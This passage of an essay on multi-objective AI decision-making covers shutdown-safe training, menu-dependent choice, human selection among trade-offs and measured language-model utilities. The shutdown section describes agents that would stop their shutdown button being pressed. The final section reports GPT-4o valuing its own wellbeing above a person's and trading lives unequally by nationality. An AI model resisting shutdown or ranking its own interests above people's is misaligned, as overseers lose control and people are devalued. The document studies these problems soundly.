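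Petersen also accepts that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Safety also depends on further conditions in Thornley's proposal, and Petersen had not yet worked out how his own rule would combine with them.

### Training agents to have gaps in their preferences

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from a theorem that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates. Under six assumptions about how an agent ranks lotteries and plans ahead, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown will try to press the button itself. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but no preference between runs of different lengths.

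Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a training method for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could lengthen a run by delaying their own shutdown. The reward depended on the coins an agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The researchers reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had chosen often in recent runs.

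For example, with two possible lengths and a discount of 0.9, an agent that has just made a long run gets its next reward multiplied by about 0.95 if it makes another long run and by about 1.05 if it makes a short one. It earns the most by choosing each length about half the time and collecting as many coins as it can each time. Adding coins to the long runs gives it no reason to choose them more often, because the reward depends only on the share of the available coins it collects. This matters because an indifferent agent could also choose at random, but a small improvement to one option would make it prefer that option.

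The researchers measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths (neutrality) and how well they collected coins given the length (usefulness). The agents learned to do both.

Thorstad nevertheless argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. The definition of usefulness can leave out one such loss. If a long run offers 6 coins and a short run offers 2, an agent that chooses each run half the time and collects every coin has perfect usefulness but averages 4 coins. An ordinary agent would always choose the long run and collect 6.

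The method also complicates the relocation objection. A scalar reward can train an agent whose choices between runs fit no single ranking, even though an objector can say that the agent maximises that reward. This is possible because the reward depends on what the agent did in earlier runs and does not rank long runs against short ones. Agents in the grid worlds could not sign contracts or change their own preferences, so these results leave open whether a more capable agent's preferences would stay incomplete.

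## Choice that depends on the available options

An agent can rank all the options available to it and still have no single exchange rate between its objectives, if the weights it uses in each decision change with the set of options.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. Her choices violate property α, but they make sense once we know about her manners. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

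Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the guest's case from that of the diner who switched to steak when he heard about the frog's legs. The diner wants good steak whatever else is on offer, and he only learns something about the kitchen from the longer menu. But nobody can state the guest's standard without mentioning what else is in the basket.

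Even so, the apple example does not show that an exchange rate can vary, because a fixed rate explains the guest's choices if the politeness score depends on which fruit is available. Suppose an apple is worth 3 points of enjoyment, taking the last fruit of its kind loses 5 points of politeness, and the guest weights the two equally. She then takes an apple when there are two but leaves it when it is the last one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also imagine someone who loves mangoes, has not eaten one for five years, and takes the last one at a party. If that mango is worth 8 points of enjoyment, the same weights explain this choice too.

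### Bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory studies how people with conflicting interests should share the gains from cooperating. In some cases it covers, the exchange rate changes. The disagreement point is what each person gets if they fail to agree.

The Nash solution picks the option that maximizes the product of people's gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for two people, first finds the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. These two maximums form an ideal point, which is usually not an available option. The solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the Pareto front.

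Suppose the delivery robot's speed score is its customers' utility, its safety score is the pedestrians' utility, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The robot may randomize among policies.

| Menu | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 5) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| The first menu, without speed scores above 5 | (5, 5) | (3.3, 6.7) |

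No single weighted sum fits the first two rows. On the first menu, (5, 5) has the highest sum only if speed and safety have equal weights. On the second, (5, 2.5) has the highest sum only if safety has twice the weight of speed.

The Nash solution maximises one fixed function of the scores, the product of the gains, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. Someone making the relocation objection can say that this product is the robot's scalar objective. They cannot say the same of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it does not maximise any fixed function of the scores. It picks (5, 5) from the first menu and (3.3, 6.7) from the third, although both options are on both menus. A fixed function would have to rank (5, 5) above (3.3, 6.7) to fit the first choice and below it to fit the second.

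Luce and Raiffa gave a reason for such a switch in 1957. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe it, an arbitrator looks at how far each party falls short of the most it could have had. At (5, 5) on the first menu, customers and pedestrians are both 5 points short. On the third menu, (5, 5) gives customers the most they could have had and leaves pedestrians 5 short, so the arbitrator moves the solution to make both share the shortfall. This is a reasonable view of fairness between people, but a poor guide for an owner who cares about both speed and safety. If a new law rules out speeds above 5, she has no obvious reason to slow the robot to 3.3.

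*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that neither solution satisfies the expected utility axioms. On the first menu, both rank a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) above getting either result for certain, which violates independence.

### Wei Dai's point about procedures

LessWrong contributor Wei Dai drew a general conclusion from these solutions in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. He treated a decision procedure as a function that takes a menu of options and returns one of them. If the procedure always returns a Pareto-optimal option, the theorem implies that for each menu there are weights that make the chosen option best. But different menus may need different weights, so the procedure may not match any single weighted sum.

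Another commenter made the same point, that "for every menu, there are weights that work" is a much weaker claim than "there are weights that work for every menu". An agent is maximising a weighted sum only if the second claim is true of it.

### A rule that rescales each objective

Peitler and Schlag derive a menu-dependent rule from axioms. They begin with five conditions on how a planner should combine several people's preferences:

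- On each menu, the planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected utility axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, and someone finds it better, the planner ranks it higher.
- Exchanging preferences between people makes no difference.
- The ranking of a menu depends only on people's preferences among the options on it.
- Removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the rest.

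No rule satisfies all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken the last one. In their version, removing an option has to leave the ranking of the others unchanged only when, for each person, some mixture of the remaining options is exactly as good as the one removed. The mixture can differ from person to person. With *n* people and at least 2*n* + 4 possible options, exactly one rule meets the new conditions. This rule, which they call menu-contingent utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds the results.

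We can apply it to the robot by treating speed and safety as the two people. Suppose the robot has to choose between X = (6, 3) and Y = (3, 5).

| Menu | Total for X | Total for Y | Speed given up for one point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X, Y, (0, 3) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| X, Y, (3, 0) | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

With only two options, X gets 1 for speed and 0 for safety, Y gets the reverse, and they tie. Adding (0, 3) stretches the range of speed scores from 3–6 to 0–6. Y's speed of 3 is now halfway up the range and counts for 0.5, so Y wins. Adding (3, 0) instead stretches the range of safety scores to 0–5, and X wins because its safety score of 3 now counts for 0.6. The robot would never pick either added option, since X and Y both dominate it. Adding (4, 4) would leave X and Y tied, because the new option's scores lie within the existing ranges.

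On each menu, the rule is a linear weighting, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. But the weights depend only on the ranges, which can produce strange results. When two options conflict on two objectives, they always tie, whatever the size of the gains, so the robot would be indifferent between (6, 3) and (5.9, 10).

An example in Peitler and Schlag, taken from Pearce, raises the same problem for people. Under one option, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, the menu-contingent rule scores the first at 4 and the second at 1, so it favors giving four children one more toy each over saving the fifth child's life.

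Peitler and Schlag use this example to argue that options outside the menu can matter, such as those in which one of the other four children dies. Their second rule keeps the fifth condition, weakens the fourth, and rescales utilities over everything that could ever be on a menu. If the robot's scores can range from 0 to 10, X gets 0.9 and Y gets 0.8 on all three menus. The rule is ordinary linear weighting with fixed weights. Peitler and Schlag recommend it for public policy, where successive decisions should fit together, and the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where people want a fair share of what is achievable.

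### Including the menu in the description

Here too, one can restore a single utility function by making the menu part of each outcome, as in "B when C was available". Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no option then appears on more than one menu, so no choices could violate property α.

One proposed middle course adds to the description of an act only the features of the menu that matter to the agent. For the dinner guest, the relevant feature is whether the apple is the last one. Taking an apple from a basket of two is then the same act as taking one from a basket of ten. The more menus an observer treats as equivalent, the more choices the resulting utility function rules out.

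For a robot that uses the menu-contingent rule, the relevant features of the menu are the lowest and highest scores on each objective. The robot's choices maximise one fixed function of these four numbers and the option's own two scores. This function predicts, for example, that adding (4, 4) to the menu will not break the tie between X and Y. The description claim in the relocation objection is therefore true of this robot and has some content. But the function gives no exchange rate between speed and safety until someone specifies the menu, and an exchange rate observed on one menu may be wrong on the next.

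An observer also has to know why the agent chooses as it does before deciding which features to include. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore hold that redescription removes the inconsistency without answering Sen's argument.

### Fixing the weights in advance

The other main reply is that changing weights can waste opportunities across menus, even if each choice is Pareto-optimal on its own menu. Suppose the robot will face one of two menus with equal probability.

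| Menu | Menu-contingent rule | Fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 3), (3, 5), (0, 3) | (3, 5) | (6, 3) |
| (4, 3), (3, 6), (3, 0) | (4, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Average | (3.5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) |

An agent following the menu-contingent rule gives up 3 points of speed for 2 of safety on the first menu, and 3 points of safety for 1 of speed on the second. An agent with fixed weights does better on both objectives across the two menus because it chooses the faster option where that sacrifices little safety, and the safer option where that sacrifices little speed.

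The loss occurs only when the trade-off between the objectives differs between menus. If one menu contained X, Y and (0, 3), and the other contained X, Y and (3, 0), the menu-contingent rule would average (4.5, 4), and no other policy would beat that on both objectives.

Nisan, who wrote *A fungibility theorem*, gave the general form of this reply. An agent with a prior, meaning a probability for each situation it might face, can commit to one policy for all of them. Nisan writes that "there is only one situation". The theorem then applies once, to the choice of policy, and yields one set of weights.

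Wei Dai answered that an agent could use a bargaining solution to choose that policy. The policy would be Pareto-optimal in expectation and its weights would then stay fixed, but they would depend on the agent's prior, so no single weighted sum matches the procedure as a whole. For example, a robot that uses the Nash solution and expects only mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10) would weight the two objectives equally. If it expected only mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 5), it would give safety twice the weight.

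He accepted that a real agent has only one prior, but argued that Pareto-optimality alone gives the agent no reason to replace its procedure with one that maximises expected utility. Nisan later agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function does not need to calculate expected values when it decides.

Wei Dai is right about procedures, but he concedes most of what the objector needs in practice. Once the robot has a prior and has committed itself, its weights no longer change with the available options. An owner who can roughly predict those options and cares about average speed and safety should therefore fix the weights. The case for fixing them is weaker when the objectives belong to different people. A pedestrian who meets the robot once gains nothing from its good average performance over many streets, and may reasonably want a fair share of the decision that affects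 her.

### Control of the menu

Whoever sets the options can also influence what a menu-dependent agent chooses. If a mapping company supplies the robot's routes, it can add (0, 3) to make the robot pick Y, or (3, 0) to make it pick X. The people in the camera experiment could be influenced in a similar way, since adding a third camera that was worse than the second made the second more popular.

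The owner could have the robot discard dominated options before it calculates the ranges, but the company can easily get around this. If it adds (0, 5.1), which is slightly safer than Y and otherwise terrible, the robot will pick Y. If it adds (6.1, 0) instead, the robot will pick X.

Someone could also turn the rule into a money pump by changing the menu twice. Suppose the robot has X = (6, 3) and can switch to (2.9, 4.9) or (0, 3). The totals are 1 for X, about 1.48 for (2.9, 4.9) and 0 for (0, 3), so it switches to (2.9, 4.9). It can then switch to (5.9, 2.9) or (2.9, 0). Now (5.9, 2.9) scores about 1.59 and staying put scores 1, so the robot switches again. It ends up with (5.9, 2.9), which is slower and less safe than X.

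Adding options that nobody would choose doesn't change the Nash solution, but the solution does depend on the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, a commenter imagines two people who pool their money for one raffle ticket. Without a ticket, their utilities are 0.635 and 1. One ticket would raise them to 0.66 and 1.24, and another to 0.64 and 1.86. The Nash solution is the first ticket, because the product of the two people's gains is larger (0.006 versus 0.0043). The first person gets the ticket they prefer because they are almost indifferent to having no deal. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their indifference, or to change what happens if talks fail.

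Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each decision can justify almost any choice. Fixed weights remove some of this power, because adding an option then changes the robot's choice only if the robot picks that option. But fixed weights cannot protect the owner from a company that leaves the best route off the list.

### Weights that depend on the agent's state

People's priorities also change with their circumstances, which is easy to confuse with menu-dependence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a consumer who prefers cold salad to hot soup in warm weather and soup to salad in cold weather. The menu is the same in both cases, but an observer who ignored the weather would see the preference reverse.

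Hunger works the same way. Suppose a meal is worth 3 to someone who is hungry and 1 to someone who is full, and a rest is worth 2 to both. A hungry person eats and a full person rests, and one function of state and outcome describes both choices. It also predicts that the person will eat again when equally hungry. An observer can distinguish dependence on the state from dependence on the available options by holding the state fixed and changing the options.

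The robot's owner might want a weight on speed of 0.6 on empty streets and 0.3 near a school. The robot would pick X on empty streets, by 4.8 to 3.8, and Y near the school, by 4.4 to 3.9. The owner also has to decide how much a point near the school counts against a point on an empty street. This decision affects the robot's choice of a route that might pass through either place, but not its choices within each place.

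The relocation objection applies fully to this robot, which has one scalar objective that takes the street as an input. The owner has good reason to include the street, because the same speed does more harm near a school. By contrast, adding the route (0, 3) to the menu does not affect the customers or pedestrians if the robot never takes that route.

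## Leaving the final choice to a human

A designer who cannot say how much safety a gain in speed is worth can leave that decision to the delivery robot's owner, who will live with the result. The robot learns several policies with different balances of speed and safety, and the owner picks one, so nobody has to program the trade-off into the robot.

Hayes and colleagues support this approach because they object to an engineer making a decision that belongs to the government, as happens when the engineer writes a single reward for a reservoir. The engineer has to guess what the government wants and how the agent will respond to each number in the reward. Doubling the weight on power, for example, may not double the power produced. This guesswork can also miss better policies. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that has to engage quickly and smoothly.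 The first trained a controller with one reward and got acceptable results. The second examined the policies produced by several utility functions, some of which were better than those in the first.

### How multi-policy learning works

For the delivery robot, the method has five steps:

1. The designer records speed and safety separately while the robot trains.
2. The algorithm learns a policy for each of many scalarisation functions. Linear weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on speed produce A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10), and the lower-score rule produces B = (4, 4).
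3. It estimates each policy's scores and removes any policy that another one dominates.
4. The owner looks at the remaining policies and their scores, and picks one.
5. The robot follows that policy. If the owner changes her mind, she picks another, and the robot switches without further training.

The last step works because the Pareto front does not depend on anybody's preferences. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that the front therefore stays the same when the decision maker changes her mind, and describes a way to avoid learning a separate policy for every trade-off on it.

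Very large models need other shortcuts. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method that trains one copy of a language model for each objective, then blends the copies' parameters in proportions that suit the user. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes moving along the front one step at a time in response to feedback. Users may find this steadier than a sudden switch, but large changes take longer.

Switching policies can still be expensive outside the software. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and a government that changes its plans can face large penalties.

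*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) applies the method to an epidemic. At each decision point, the program calculates a policy for each of several weightings of the competing objectives, then simulates the policies and shows policymakers the range of likely outcomes. The policymakers choose a policy, and the program repeats the calculation at the next decision point.

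This reply goes further than Byrnes's point that a person can change the scalarisation function while the agent is running. A robot given policy B needs no scalarisation function. Training used many such functions, but none had priority until the owner chose.

### Groups with differing values

Vamplew and colleagues say that when a policy affects many people, the objectives must include everything that any of those people considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all their interests. A designer could write a utility function for the whole group in advance, but that function may represent only the average and neglect minorities. Alternatively, the agent can learn a set of policies, and the group can choose one by consultation or a vote. Choosing this way takes time, and the result of a vote depends on the voting system.

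Suppose 40 of 100 residents want policy A, 35 want C and 25 want B, and everyone who wants A or C ranks B second. If each resident votes for one policy, A wins. But 60 residents prefer B to A, and 65 prefer B to C, so B would win a series of two-way votes. Whoever chooses the voting system decides whether A or B wins, and so how the objectives are traded off.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) offers decision makers a small set of policies based on different ideas of fairness. It uses a family of scalarisation functions called generalised *p*-means. At *p* = 1, the function is the ordinary average of the groups' rewards. At *p* = 0, it is the geometric mean, which for two groups is the square root of the product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the reward of the worst-off group.

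Small changes in *p* can produce very different policies. Suppose one policy gives two groups 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. At *p* = 1 the unequal policy scores 5 and the equal one 4, while at *p* = 0 the unequal policy scores 3 and the equal one still scores 4. They tie at *p* = 0.5, so a slight change around that value can change which policy is chosen.

Kim and colleagues therefore look for a portfolio, a set of policies in which, for every *p* up to 1, at least one policy achieves a fixed share of the best possible score. In a public health programme whose staff can help only some participants at a time, three policies were enough to achieve 60% of the best possible score for every *p* up to 1. Each policy affected age and education groups differently, and the staff could see how. Kim and colleagues also prove that the size of the portfolio has an upper limit that does not grow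 with the number of groups.

People may agree on some criteria and disagree on others. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (2026) asked 51 people to respond to 12 statements representing different definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported keeping sensitive attributes, such as race, out of the decision and having equal error rates across groups. They disagreed about whether a system should select equal shares of each group when the groups have different shares of qualified members. Even the two popular criteria can conflict, because a system that ignores group membership may be unable to correct a difference in error rates.

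### Ruth Chang's proposal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and leave only those for people to settle. She calls a choice hard when its options are on a par.

She distinguishes hard choices from other cases in which a machine might lack an answer. She thinks an agent may choose at random when it is uncertain, when its options are incomparable, or when a concept is too vague to decide between them. But in a hard choice, she says, it is "never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". By "intrinsically" she means because of how the options relate to one another, rather than for an outside reason such as saving time.

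People facing a hard choice can also commit to one option. Chang gives the example of choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a commercial lawyer in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. Someone who commits to philosophy gains a new reason to be a philosopher. She could instead drift into either career without committing, which Chang thinks would be a shame.

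According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a 2025 talk that it would not be enough for a machine to predict which commitment a person would make, because if the person never actually commits, the machine's values and hers will drift apart. In the interview, Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. The choices need not be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

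Chang's account gives an unusual answer to the relocation objection. Suppose the robot's owner is choosing between A and C, decides to be a considerate neighbour, and picks C. Her commitment gives her a reason to favour safety next time. If Chang is right, she created part of an exchange rate by choosing, rather than consulting one she already had. An objector could still describe her choice afterwards with a scalar function, but nobody could have found that function in her preferences beforehand.

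Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project on this idea, *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, funded through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes it as one of 20 projects that received seed grants of up to £200,000.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, with a grant from the national research funder UKRI, that uses simplified "toy" models. In the part on recruitment, the system alerts the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par. The committee decides what matters most, and the system uses the answer in later decisions. The team is also developing an app that helps people work through hard choices in their own lives and asks what they are willing to commit to. A separate project, still at an early stage, would build personalised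 algorithms for senior British and American military commanders. The faculty gives no test results for any of these. In February 2026, Chang was still saying that models need to learn to recognise hard choices, and she expected the change to be expensive.

### Kangyu Wang's critique

In *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* (2025), Kangyu Wang argues that current agents lack an ability that Chang's proposal requires. Wang defines a hard choice as one between incommensurable options, where the agent prefers neither but is not indifferent between them. He says agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify hard choices and could not resolve them even if they did.

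The identification problem affects both main methods for handling several objectives. A robot that weights speed and safety equally treats A and C as equally good, so it prefers the slightly faster A+ = (11, 0) to C. But an owner who found the choice between A and C hard would still be undecided between A+ and C.

A robot that only checks for Pareto-dominance makes the opposite mistake. It cannot rank A and C, and it also cannot rank (10, 0) and (9.9, 9), even though almost any owner would give up a tenth of a point of speed for 9 points of safety. If the robot asked about every pair it could not rank, it would ask constantly, and most of its questions would be easy.

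Wang also thinks that the problem makes training on people's preferences an unreliable way to align systems, because people's answers to a hard choice do not show that they consider one option better.

Leaving the final choice to a human is the usual remedy, but Wang argues that it is insufficient in many settings. If a child steps off the kerb, for example, the delivery robot has to brake or swerve at once, and its owner may be asleep.

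As an alternative, he explores an ensemble, a group of models that evaluate the same options. If their rankings agree, the agent can act on them. If they differ, the choice may be hard. For example, three models could give speed weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three rank (9.9, 9) above (10, 0), but they don't all rank A+ and C the same way, so the ensemble flags only the choice between A+ and C as hard.

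Wang considers this the most promising option, but he knows of no technique that would let a machine resolve a hard choice as humans can, by deliberating and changing their goals. Current agents cannot change their own goals, so an ensemble that has found a hard choice must ask someone or pick arbitrarily. Giving agents this ability would create another danger, because they might abandon the objectives their owners care about.

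The ensemble is also open to the relocation objection, because someone has to choose its members. If the weights ran only from 0.40 to 0.45, every model would prefer C to A, and the robot would never tell its owner that the choice was hard. Even two models with the same weights might disagree because one has overestimated the risk on a certain street, and the owner would then have to settle a question of fact that more data could answer.

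### Which options to show

An owner who picks a policy from a list depends on whoever made the list. The number of Pareto-optimal policies usually rises with the number of objectives, because a policy only needs to be good in one respect to avoid being dominated. If 1,000 policies had independent random scores, we would expect about 7 to be Pareto-optimal with two objectives, 29 with three, 76 with four and 765 with ten. Vamplew and colleagues note that most research considers two to four objectives. A system based on one well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten.

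People struggle to compare hundreds of policies, so researchers look for ways to shorten the list. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to summarise sets of policies for the decision maker. An earlier survey, *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2023), covers ways to visualise and explore such sets.

Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three rules for selecting a fixed number of options to display. All three measure differences between options by adding up differences on each objective:

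- Uniformity makes the two most similar displayed options as different as possible.
- Coverage makes sure that no hidden option is far from a displayed one.
- Directed coverage resembles coverage, but counts only the objectives on which the hidden option is better.

If the robot's screen has room for two policies, uniformity selects A and C because they are 20 points apart, while B is 10 points from each. Directed coverage also selects A and C. An owner who would have chosen B never sees it, and linear weights would never have selected it either.

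These rules also set an exchange rate between the objectives. Uniformity measures how far apart two policies are by adding up their differences in speed and safety, so it treats one point of speed as equal to one point of safety. Suppose the policies are A, X = (6, 3), Y = (3, 5) and C, and the screen has room for three. Uniformity shows A, Y and C, because the closest pair is 8 points apart, and with X in place of Y it would be 7. If the designer scores speed out of 100 instead of 10, the rule shows X instead of Y, so the choice of units changes what the owner sees.

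Boehmer and Wittmann also find that improving a policy can remove it from the display. With the original scores, raising Y's safety from 5 to 6.5 brings Y closer to C, so uniformity replaces Y with X. Coverage can also drop a policy because it has improved, but directed coverage, which they designed, never does.

The rules were tested on three collections of problems, one of which contains policies for simulated agents with two objectives. On that collection, the worst-covered policy was on average 2.8 to 4.8 times as far from a displayed policy under directed coverage as under coverage, so the rules produce clearly different menus. Finding the best set is NP-hard for all three rules once there are three objectives, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

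A person who selects the options by hand makes trade-offs too. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) highlights three policies from a larger set: a climate policy, an economic policy and a compromise. The researchers chose the climate policy over the option with the lowest warming because it brings large economic gains for only slightly more warming. Their judgement is sensible, but a government that sees only the three highlighted policies accepts that judgement without discussion.

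By leaving policies out, the robot's designer can steer the owner in the same way, much as the mapping company could steer the robot.

### How to describe the options

A table of average scores doesn't show how much a policy's scores vary. A policy with an average safety score of 4 might score 4 every day, or it might score 10 on two days out of five and 0 on the others. An owner who cares about each pedestrian needs to know which, so the designer has to decide whether to show the average, the worst day or both.

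Separate scores help a robot's owner work out why she disagrees with it. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that destroyed a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. Its owner can say that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or that she would accept that risk.

Designers can also demonstrate policies to people. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) is a user study of different ways of doing this. Participants gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world and avoided lava, then assessed its updated policy. The researchers had trained six policies with different preferences. In a world like this, two policies that differ only near lava would look identical in a demonstration without lava, so whoever selects the demonstrations decides which differences people can notice.

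### When to ask

An agent should ask its owner often enough that it doesn't make her decisions for her, but not so often that it wastes her time. The method in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) chooses, at each moment, the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus expected future cost. Each answer occupies the human for a while, so other tasks have to wait. A simpler method that ignores this delay tends to ask too often and to search too little for answers on its own.

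Suppose a company has 20 robots, each robot faces one hard choice an hour, and the owner needs five minutes to settle each one. She can settle only 12 an hour, so the company needs a rule for choosing which eight she won't see. Any sensible rule compares what is at stake in each case. If one robot risks delivering a parcel late and another risks frightening a pedestrian, the rule has to compare a loss of speed with a loss of safety, which is the comparison the company wanted to leave to the owner.

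The system may also have to decide whom to ask. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes every technical choice in learning from preferences as a choice about values, including the method for deciding whom to ask.

### How people choose among trade-offs

The reply also assumes that people choose well from the options they see. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* describes a 2022 experiment that tested this with money. Each participant chose from nine menus of 3 options and one menu of 13. Most of the options were sums, which paid 50 cents multiplied by the answer. Each menu also had a default, shown as a single number. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that people were more likely to take the default when the menu was larger.

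Adding options made the default more popular, which could not have happened if everyone had picked the largest amount. People probably kept the default because working out 12 sums takes effort. The robot's owner might likewise keep the factory setting when faced with a long list of policies, in which case the designer who set the default has made the owner's decision. Even a short menu does not guarantee consistent choices, as the camera experiment showed.

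Some systems avoid long lists of options by having the user compare only a few. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) describes a method that shows users pairs of policies and finds a suitable one with as few questions as possible. This is efficient if the user has stable preferences that the comparisons can reveal.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced comparisons can misrepresent someone whose values conflict. For example, suppose a system's owner chooses A+ over A in 95% of comparisons, but picks at random when the system makes her compare either of them with C. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. If it gives A and C equal scores to match her random choices between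 them, it must predict that she would also choose A+ over C in 95% of comparisons, but she does so in only half.

Other systems let people adjust an option instead of ranking several. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) compared three methods in a user study on the layout of a computer interface. In one, participants moved up to three elements, and the program then displayed the Pareto-optimal layout closest to theirs. They could repeat this until they were satisfied. The designer still has to define "closest", just as a designer has to choose the rules for shortening a list.

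*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies an interactive method to real radiotherapy plans for cervical cancer and describes a separate user study on selecting images. It reports that the method helps people reach a decision and makes them more confident in it. Confidence is useful to a doctor who has to defend a plan, but it does not show that she would have chosen the same plan after seeing all the others.

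### Whether moving the trade-off is a defect

The objector can accept the case for human choice and still say that the trade-off has moved, this time from the machine to a person. That is true, and Hayes and colleagues see it as the reason to use the method. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (2025) points out that putting safety before autonomy, or accuracy before fairness, often calls for moral judgement. A government that chooses how to run a reservoir can explain its choice to farmers and to people at risk of flooding, and they can vote it out. They can't get an explanation from a weight that an engineer adjusted until the agent's behaviour looked acceptable, or vote it out.

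The person must have real control for this to work. The reservoir is a favourable case because it has few objectives, and the government has months to decide and can ask for more policies if it dislikes the ones it sees. The delivery robot's owner can choose a policy in advance and review it every month, and the robot can act on it within a fraction of a second. Her case would be less favourable if she had to settle each encounter on the pavement herself.

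The designer still makes the smaller trade-offs in the display, the descriptions and the timing of questions. If the screen shows only A and C, it would be unfair to hold the owner responsible for not choosing B. The designer can reduce this influence by publishing the rule that shortens the list and letting the owner search the full set. For example, the owner could find B by searching for every policy that scores at least 3 on both objectives.

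## Whether trained AI systems show a single exchange rate

Developers train language models on several goals, such as being helpful, accurate and harmless, but rarely write down how much of one goal the model should give up for another. Researchers can still ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one utility function fits its answers.

### How *Utility Engineering* measured preferences

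Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical model of noisy choices. It gives each outcome *x* a utility that varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

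Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the mean of *x* is 1 point above the mean of *y* and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on answers that they had left out of the fit. The utilities predicted these answers better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a lottery was to the expected utility of the prizes. The researchers also asked questions with free-text answers, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

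These results support the description claim in the relocation objection, at least for answers to this kind of question. The evidence for the mechanism claim is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activations, and in larger models these predictions were almost as good as the fitted utilities. This shows that the model contains information about its utilities, but not that it uses that information to choose.

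### Exchange rates between lives

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good and fitted a curve to the results:

utility of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a later post, *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium uses a similar method and puts GPT-4o's original rate at roughly 20 American lives for 1 Nigerian life.

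Even with a perfect fit, the exchange rate between two goods can vary with quantity. The rate is constant if both goods have the same *a*. But if one good has a utility of ln(*N*) and the other 2 × ln(*N*), 2 units of the second are worth 4 of the first, while 10 units are worth 100.

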